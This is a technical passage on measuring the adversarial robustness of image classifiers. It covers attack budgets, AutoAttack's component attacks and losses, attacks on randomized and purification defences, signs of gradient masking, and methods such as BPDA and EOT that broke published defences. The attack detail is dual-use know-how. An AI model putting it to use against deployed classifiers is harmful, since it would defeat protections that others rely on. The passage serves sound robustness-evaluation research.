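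Another experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows that multiplying by ten is safer than doubling. They ran three scores-only attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier with 75% clean accuracy, using 100 images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack as the number of score comparisons per step increases.

| Comparisons per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
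| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A tester who used only ZOO and doubled its budget from 256 to 512 would have seen accuracy fall by three percentage points. The tester could easily have concluded that accuracy had leveled off and reported a robust accuracy of about 70% for a classifier whose true robust accuracy is zero.

Extra budget can go into restarting an attack instead of running it longer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, wrote a program that divides a fixed number of passes through an image classifier among several attacks, each time choosing the addition that improves the estimate most per pass. Under an L-infinity limit, it used 45% of a budget of 4,000 passes on restarts from new random points, and 73% of a budget of 12,000. A single run could use up to 1,000 passes, but three of the four main runs in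 the larger budget stopped short of that. After a certain point, restarting improved the estimate more per pass than continuing the same run.

Many testers instead use AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to the advice of Carlini and colleagues, because it includes varied attacks and checks their convergence automatically. Fixed settings make results comparable, but Scionis and colleagues object that the package does not indicate how many failures it misses. Under an L1 limit, their own combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 classifiers with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. They score each combination against the best result from their whole pool of attacks, so even a combination with a perfect score could miss failures that an attack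 outside the pool would find.

### A worked example

Suppose a team attacks 1,000 images with a gradient attack at five budgets. The failures include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The last column assumes that the attack continues from where it stopped and skips images on which it has already succeeded.

| Steps per image | Failures | New failures | Extra steps per new failure |
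|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | | |
| 100 | 352 | 42 | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 366 | 14 | about 42,000 |
| 10,000 | 369 | 3 | about 1.9 million |
| 100,000 | 370 | 1 | about 57 million |

With a threshold of 5 new failures, the team could have stopped at 10,000 steps, and the last run confirms that this attack had few failures left to find. The worst-case failure rate on these images is at least 37%, but the curve is not evidence that the rate is about 37%.

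The curve levels off at $h \times r$, where $h$ is the worst-case failure rate and $r$ is the share of failing inputs on which this attack would succeed if it ran forever. Both quantities are unknown, so a plateau at 37% fits $h = 37\%$ and $r = 1$ as well as it fits $h = 74\%$ and $r = 0.5$. More steps bring the curve closer to $h \times r$ without changing either quantity, whereas a different attack has a different $r$. For example, a gradient attack can reach a point where every small step lowers the loss, and it will stay there however many steps it has left, even if a failing variant exists elsewhere within the limit.

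The team then tries a different attack on the 630 surviving images, one that starts from wrongly labelled images and moves towards the originals. If this breaks 45 of them, the total is 415 and the failure rate is at least 41.5%. The first curve was flat because the first attack could find no more failures, even though more existed. If a third attack, also quite different from the others, adds only 4, the team can reasonably stop, with a lower bound of 41.9%.

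Something similar happened to a real defence, a group of networks trained to differ from one another. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, but more steps did not lower it further. Running the attack three times per image then lowered accuracy to 7%, and an attack that starts from misclassified images lowered it to 5%. Repeating that last attack on the images still classified correctly lowered accuracy to zero, which showed that every image that had withstood the attack at the 10% plateau had a failing variant.

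### How many queries a black-box attacker needs

If attackers can't see the weights, a limit on queries might keep their success rate well below the white-box failure rate. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) define the query complexity of a training method as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can reach half the white-box failure rate, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an earlier definition, which expresses the number of queries as a function of the number of inputs to attack. Under that definition, a perfect attacker must find a failure wherever one exists.

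The attacker in Głuch and Urbanke's definition has unlimited computation and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data. Without this last restriction, if the training method involves no randomness, the attacker could train an exact copy of the classifier and would need no queries.

Their main lower bound comes from counting. With two labels, each query has two possible answers, so $q$ queries can lead to at most $2^q$ different sets of answers, and the attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ attack plans. (A plan is a rule that states which change to make to each input.) Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then $2^q$ plans work against at most a share $2^q s$, and an attacker who must succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ needs

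$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

If the best plan works on one possible classifier in a million, the bound guarantees only that an attack needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time. To guarantee 1,000 queries, $s$ would have to be around $2^{-1000}$, so training would have to produce label boundaries that are extremely hard to predict.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its behaviour in one region reveals almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. For a simple task with points on two parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries an attacker needs must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the classifier is instead a single straight boundary, they expect the attacker to need only enough queries to locate two points on it, however much training data there was.

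Neural networks probably fall in between. For a small type of network that separates two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, they use a simplified model of the network's errors to argue that the minimum number of queries an attack needs is proportional to $d$. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid with about $d^2$ parameters, so roughly $d^2$ queries should be enough. With 500 dimensions, the range is about 500 to 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that, for many training methods, the guaranteed minimum grows only logarithmically as clean error falls. If the white-box failure rate stays the same, halving the clean error adds one query.

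These results concern artificial tasks, and nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for a large image or text classifier. In practice, *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) reports that most black-box methods need a number of queries proportional to the size of the image, though the constant of proportionality can be small. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 evaluations of the model, fewer than the 3,072 values in one image. A limit of a few thousand queries per image would not have protected that classifier.

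## Attacking image classifiers within a perturbation limit

The standard attacks on image classifiers look for an allowed change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible. White-box attacks do this by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

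$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst case because the best direction for each pixel never changes. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it a short distance away. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, treat FGSM as a bare minimum, since a model that fails against it isn't robust in any meaningful sense. Withstanding FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, as shown by the CIFAR-10 network that had 0.01% accuracy under a longer attack.

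Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an L-infinity limit, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which replaces an image outside the limit with the nearest allowed one. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on the 255-step scale and the limit is 8, so the pixel can range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and a step of 2 takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. A pixel that started at 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. Under an L2 limit, the attack divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it is too long.

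PGD's success depends heavily on the step size. Ten steps of 0.5 can move a pixel by at most 5, so they can't reach a limit of 8, while very large steps make pixels jump between the two ends of their range. The starting point matters too, because from some points the attack gets stuck before the label changes. Testers therefore restart PGD from random points within the limit and count the image as a failure if any run succeeds. Restarts don't help if a run has no chance of success on an image, but if each run independently has a 30% chance, five runs have an 83% chance of at least one success.

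### A gradient attack that sets its own step size

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to address the problem of badly chosen settings. With it, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for all but one of 49 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

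Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, enough to take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move. In a 100-iteration run, the program checks whether to halve the step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it didn't halve the step size at the last check and the highest loss found hasn't improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

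APGD explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. With a larger budget, it explores for longer, so the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. A tester who wants a budget curve for APGD must therefore run it separately at each budget.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers. When all used the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was modest, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the single best PGD setting. But the best setting varied between classifiers, and testers who use APGD don't have to find it. APGD did worse mainly on classifiers with misleading gradients, where PGD with huge steps worked better because it acted more like a random search.

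### Why the loss function matters

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. Write $z_i$ for the logit of label $i$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y = e^{z_y}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the classifier is extremely confident, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_i$ is nearly 0, so the whole gradient is tiny. Computers store numbers with limited precision and may round the gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.

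Multiplying every logit by 100 can make the gradient vanish without changing any predicted label. If the logits are 10, 8 and 4 and the first label is correct, $p_y$ is about 0.88 and the gradient is useful. If they are 1,000, 800 and 400, the other two probabilities are below $10^{-86}$, which is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so the gradient becomes zero.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem:

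$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, because each difference cancels it. Both sets of logits above give $-1/3$. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 while the label is correct, and becomes positive when the label is wrong. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would be $-1$ for every correctly labelled image and the attack would have no slope to follow.

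One classifier that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%, but APGD with a version of the DLR loss lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy far more effective on the same classifier.

AutoAttack uses the targeted version of the DLR loss, which compares the correct label with one chosen wrong label $t$:

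$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)},$$

where $s_4$ is the fourth-largest logit. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits, and any wrong label counts as a success. Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the untargeted attack with five restarts left 48.4% accuracy and the targeted attack left 35.9%.

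The DLR loss needs at least three labels, and its targeted version needs at least four, so neither works for a detector with only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless". A tester can instead use the plain difference between the two logits. This loss depends on the scale of the logits, but its gradient doesn't vanish merely because the classifier is confident.

### FAB and Square

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes a failure. At each iteration, it uses the logits and gradients at the current image to approximate the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance to this flat boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute values of that gap's gradient, as in the logistic regression example. FAB moves towards the nearest point on the boundary while staying close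 to the original image. When it reaches a wrong label, it moves part of the way back and continues, keeping the closest failure it has found. AutoAttack counts the result only if it lies within the limit.

Square attack needs only the classifier's output scores. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the loss improves, and then tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search proceeds. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it can find failures in a classifier whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

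| Attack in AutoAttack | Uses gradients | What it looks for | Default effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Yes | Any failure within the limit | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Yes | Any failure within the limit | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Yes | The nearest failure | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Square | No | Any failure within the limit | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

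The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions five restarts for the gradient attacks, but their detailed description gives the numbers in the table.

### Combining results input by input

Suppose one attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images, another breaks 380, and together they break 450. The worst-case failure rate is then at least 45%, because each of those 450 images has a known failing variant. Reporting only the first attack's 40% would leave out the 50 images that only the second attack breaks, and averaging the two rates to get 39% would understate the failure rate even more.

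For $n$ images and a set of attacks, the combined estimate is

$$\text{failure rate} \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{attack } a \text{ breaks image } i].$$

An image counts as a failure if any attack on it succeeds, so adding an attack can't lower the estimated failure rate. It also can't raise the estimate above the true worst-case rate for these images, provided that the tester checks that every successful altered image is within the limit.

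Combining attacks helps more against some classifiers than others. Croce and Hein's four attacks individually reduced one classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8%. Together they reduced it to 26.9%, about two points lower than the best single attack. For a typical adversarially trained classifier, combining the attacks often lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points beyond the best single attack.

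AutoAttack saves time by running the attacks in order and passing on only the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This makes later attacks look weaker than they would if run alone. In the example above, the second attack would receive 600 images and break 50 of them, even though it can break 380 of the full 1,000.

*Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured what each stage adds. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and counted forward and backward passes. The table compares an adversarially trained network with one whose defence relies on misleading gradients.

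| Attacks run so far | Trained network: images broken | Passes per image | Misleading gradients: images broken | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| Plus APGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| Plus Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the first network, FAB and Square used 78% of the passes and found nothing new. Melis and colleagues conclude that they aren't worth the computation on classifiers that don't mask their gradients. But a tester may not know beforehand whether a classifier masks its gradients, and Square raised the second network's failure rate by 11 points. The full sequence took about 41 minutes on the first network, compared with 9 minutes for the two APGD attacks. The extra half hour seems worthwhile for a final result, though the two APGD attacks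 may be enough for routine checks during development.

### From one limit to every limit

APGD and Square are fixed-limit attacks. They look for any failure within a given epsilon, so a new limit usually means a new run. A minimum-distance attack such as FAB instead returns, for each image $i$, the size $d_i$ of the smallest failing change it found. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any change have $d_i = 0$. One set of distances gives an estimate at every limit:

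$$\text{failure rate}(\epsilon) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,d_i \le \epsilon\,].$$

If five images have distances of 0, 3/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255, the failure rate is at least 40% at a limit of 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 80% at 10/255. These are lower bounds because the attack may have missed a closer failure. To combine several minimum-distance attacks, the tester takes the smallest distance found for each image.

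Scionis and colleagues built their combinations, or ensembles, entirely from minimum-distance attacks. They used 30 robust classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each test. Their pool contained seven attack algorithms, including a version of APGD that shrinks its limit after a success and expands it after a failure. Each algorithm could also target the nine most likely wrong labels, and most could restart from five random points. The program chose its combinations using 17 of the classifiers, and the researchers tested them on the other 13. On these new classifiers, the combinations' scores for closeness to the whole pool's best result were less than 0.4 points lower.

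The table shows on how many of the 13 test classifiers the largest ensemble, with 12,000 passes per image, matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual limit | Mean robust accuracy at that limit, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

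The results at the usual limit are the cleaner comparison, because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve and Scionis and colleagues approximated one by running it at ten limits per classifier and drawing straight lines between the results. The ensemble's largest gain at the usual limit was on an ImageNet classifier under L2, where it reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under L-infinity, the most common norm in robustness research, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger on average. A tester who has the resources should run both and combine their results image by image.

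The curves also show how much a ranking can depend on the chosen limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved at least five places. At the usual limit of 0.5, AutoAttack left one classifier with 71.1% accuracy and another with 58.9%, but the second does better at larger limits. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking classifiers by the area under the curve, and on this index the second scores slightly higher, with 60.4 to the first's 59.5.

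That index avoids an arbitrary choice of limit, but the area includes limits large enough to break every classifier in the pool, and changes that big may alter what the picture shows. The curve is more useful than its area for estimating a failure rate, because the tester can read off the rate at the limit in the threat model.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving computation by rejecting a new classifier if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, because more passes can only lower the new classifier's curve. This is sensible for screening, but a better attack might lower the established classifier's curve too.

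Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles don't reliably test defences whose gradients are misleading, because every attack in their pool uses gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square, a gradient-free attack, for those cases.

### Classifiers that choose at random

AutoAttack's standard settings are designed for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image. Some defences add randomness, which makes each gradient noisy and can produce a wrong label by chance. Attacks usually handle noisy gradients with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random runs of the defence.

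Croce and Hein made a separate version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers. It averages 20 gradients per APGD step and accepts a change in Square only if the loss improves on average over 20 passes. It omits FAB because FAB stops at or near the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct label.

Chance can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a defended classifier mislabels some image 5% of the time, whatever the attacker does. Over 100 independent runs, the probability of at least one wrong label is 99.4%. Counting that one error as a successful attack overstates the failure rate of a single submission. But if the program stops at that error and saves the image, a fresh run will probably label it correctly, and the tester may miss a variant that fails more reliably.

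*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found the second error in AutoAttack's released code, which accepted an image after the classifier mislabelled it once. The corrected program evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. The correction lowered robust accuracy under an L-infinity limit by 6 to 11 points on three defences.

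The threat model should therefore state how many times an attacker may submit the same image. If only one submission is allowed, the failure rate should average over the randomness. If a hundred are allowed and one wrong label is enough, the image that is misclassified 5% of the time is almost certain to fail.

### Defences that clean the image first

Input purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before classification. DiffPure, a well-known example, adds noise to the image and then removes it over many steps with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against such defences. Gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow very large as they pass back through the steps, storing all the steps takes too much memory, and the added noise makes results vary.

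DiffPure's developers used approximate gradients because of the memory problem. Others later attacked the same kind of purifier on CIFAR-10, always with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The main studies are *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

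| Attack | Source of the result | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with approximate gradients | DiffPure's developers | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack with gradients from a shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 63.6% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models, as released | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | 62.1% |
| The same program after correction | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | 56.3% |
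| PGD, 20 steps, 10 gradients averaged | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | 56.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 gradients averaged | Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| APGD with exact gradients, 20 averaged | Du and colleagues | 42.8% |

The tests used different samples of images, so differences of a few points could be sampling error, but the fall from 70.6% to about 45% is far too large for that. Lee and Kim's two results are especially informative because both attacks used gradients from the same shortened purifier. Plain PGD with averaged gradients still found failures on 17% more of the images than AutoAttack did. On another purifier the gap was 26 points. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients for these defences.

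Du and colleagues also separated the search for failing images from the final scoring. They purified each attacked image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. This lowered accuracy on their own attack images from 45.7% with a single purification to 42.8%, but raised it from 55.5% to 61.6% on images made with the method from *DiffAttack*. Some of that method's apparent successes were therefore probably due to chance.

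*AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows the newer practice when it tests its own purifier, using 200 PGD steps and 20 averaged gradients. When it compares the purifier with adversarially trained classifiers, however, it uses AutoAttack on both for fairness. This probably favours the purifier, because AutoAttack isn't equally strong against both kinds of defence. It would be fairer to test each defence with the strongest known attack against it.

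### Classifiers with sudden jumps

Like randomness, abrupt jumps in a classifier's output can make it hard to attack. Croce and Hein tested a classifier with such jumps, which make the gradient a poor guide to the effect of the next step. Its clean accuracy was 79.3%. FAB left accuracy unchanged, the two APGD attacks reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square reduced it to 20.4%. Together, the four attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack exposed the defence's weakness, but its default budget was too small to measure the full extent.

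Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a classifier with similar jumps, whose answer for one image also depends on the other images in the batch. Because standard gradient attacks don't suit this classifier, Wang runs APGD on two smoother stand-ins and tests the resulting images on the real classifier. Wang also uses the Square attack. Under these attacks, the method improves the robust accuracy of four existing CIFAR-10 classifiers by 1.6 to 5.6 points. But Wang defines the worst case as the lowest accuracy under any one attack, which is like reporting 40% instead of 45% in the earlier example. Counting an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it could reduce or eliminate the smaller gains. The threat model is also incomplete because Wang doesn't specify whether the attacker can choose the other images in the batch.

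## Checking whether the attack was too weak

A gradient attack may find few failures because few exist, or because the classifier's gradients don't lead to them. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. It can make a fragile classifier look robust, but it often leaves signs in the results, because an attack using misleading gradients behaves differently from an effective attack that has found the few failures that exist.

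### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of masking that follow from a defence's design. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some step in the defence has no useful slope or because of numerical error. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the slope there is zero, but by 0.71 the code has jumped to 1111111000.

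Random gradients occur when a defence makes random choices each time it runs. For example, stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random, so the gradient from one run is computed on a different network from the one used in the next run.

Defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run, often have vanishing or exploding gradients, which an attack cannot use. The gradient through the whole chain is roughly the product of the slopes at each stage. If 100 stages each have a slope of 0.5, the product is about $10^{-30}$, and if each has a slope of 2, it is about $10^{30}$.

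### A numerical example

Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 as input. It computes a score $z = 10{,}000\,(x - 0.5)$ and gives the label "light" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The pixel's value is 0.52 and the correct label is "light". The perturbation limit is 0.03, so an attacker can choose any value from 0.49 to 0.55. Every value below 0.5 gets the wrong label.

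At 0.52 the score is 200. The slope of the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, is $-10{,}000\,(1-p)$, and $1-p$ is about $10^{-87}$. As with the scaled-up logits earlier, the computer rounds the slope to zero, so PGD starting from the original pixel stays at 0.52 however many steps it takes. A tester would count the pixel as robust.

Yet the classifier fails on a sixth of the allowed range, so random guessing would find a failure in only about six tries. An attack that lowers $z$ directly can follow a slope of 10,000, and it reaches 0.49 in three steps of 0.01.

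Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier whose developers had replaced the usual training loss. Its largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing all the logits by a large constant lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. The division doesn't change which class the classifier predicts, so the drop showed that the original attack was weak.

### The warning signs

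If an attack works properly, some results must rank in a certain order. Athalye and colleagues list several violations of that order that suggest gradient masking, though they don't expect the list to catch every case.

A one-step attack such as FGSM should not beat a many-step attack such as PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so if FGSM does better at the same perturbation limit, PGD has probably got stuck. Comparing the two attacks image by image helps, because PGD can fool the classifier on more images in total and still fail on some where FGSM succeeds.

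Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either. When they do, the white-box attack is probably relying on misleading gradients. The original results for thermometer encoding showed this sign. An adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network.

The comparison is informative only if the black-box attack is strong. Many developers use transferred images, which take little computation to make. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. An attack that queries the classifier directly is a better check.

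If the perturbation is unlimited, an attack should make the classifier fail on every image, because the attacker can replace the image with anything. A limit of 0.5 also allows a useful check. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The developers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this limit. They took the rapid fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence against masking, but accuracy above 10% at 0.5 proves that their attack was missing failures.

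Random search should not find failures that a gradient-based attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit. If the defence is random, however, the search may succeed for reasons other than a weak gradient-based attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random changes per image against a classifier built from generative models, and its accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. But they found that it mislabelled even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so repeatedly resubmitting the same image would have worked too.

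The last sign, that more steps change nothing, is harder to interpret, because the budget curve of a good attack also levels off eventually. A curve that is flat from the start is suspicious. Plotting the loss helps to tell these cases apart. In the one-pixel example, the loss would never move. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss jumped up and down without a steady trend, and the few failures seemed to occur by chance. Athalye and colleagues list a related check that is easier to interpret: a much larger perturbation limit should produce many more failures.

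Some reported accuracies are suspiciously high. One defence's developers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to alter the label people give. The diverse group of networks that later fell from 48% to zero had a higher reported robust accuracy than a leading adversarially trained model. In its developers' tests, PGD was also a weaker attack than a version that differs only in starting from the original image, which suggests that ten steps were too few.

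An attack can also fail because of a programming error. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image on the attack's path, even if the classifier labelled that image correctly and an earlier one incorrectly. Evaluators can detect this error by recording whether the classifier mislabelled any image on the path and comparing that with the result for the returned image.

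### Repairing the attack

If a step in the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth function for it. Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as though the blocked step were smooth. For a cleaning step $c$ that changes the image only slightly, the simplest substitute is to pretend that it changes nothing:

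$$\nabla_x f(c(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = c(x)}.$$

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, on the 255-step scale. Pixels at 107 and 108 both become 96, so the true slope there is zero. BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at 96 and applies it to the original pixel, 107. If the gradient points upwards, the pixel moves to 109, then 111, then 113, which rounds to 128. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps.

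The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model.

Against random defences, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many runs. The result estimates the gradient of the defence's average output:

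$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[f(x, r)\big] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_m)}{m}.$$

Here $r$ is the defence's random choices in one run, and $m$ is the number of runs. Ten gradients per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which its developers had tested only with a one-step attack. For random resizing and padding, the developers had attacked a small fixed set of random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced this defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a failure only if the classifier misclassified it in all ten runs.

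Averaging also smooths sudden jumps in a classifier that isn't random. Tramèr and colleagues used it against k-Winners-Take-All, averaging gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image for each step.

When gradients vanish or explode, an attacker can sometimes use a different solution, called reparameterisation. The attacker searches only among images that the cleaning process would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through that process. Athalye and colleagues tried this against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. They found failing images among those the generator could make. These images would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, but the real one altered them often enough that the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

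An attack with a good gradient can still fail if it maximises the wrong loss. The classifier with logits near −200 turns each image into a list of features and chooses the label whose fixed centre is closest to them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore dropped cross-entropy and minimised the distance from the image's features to each wrong label's centre in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

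Detectors need an even more carefully chosen loss. *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to an image and flags it if the logits change in an unusual way. This catches standard attacks because their images are either so close to the boundary that noise flips the label or so far past it that the classifier is abnormally confident. The detector's developers tested it against EOT with the usual loss and reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary photograph with a different label and altered the attacked image until its logits matched the photograph's. The detector then caught at most 17% of the attacks. When they averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier.

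### What became of published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences presented at a single 2018 conference as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy after the new attack | Outcome for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% | Broken (claimed 50%) |
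| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | 0% | Broken (claimed over 60%) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detection method | Shattered | 5% | Broken |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | 0% | Broken |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 0% | Broken (claimed 33%) |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% | Broken (claimed 46%) |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% | Partly broken |
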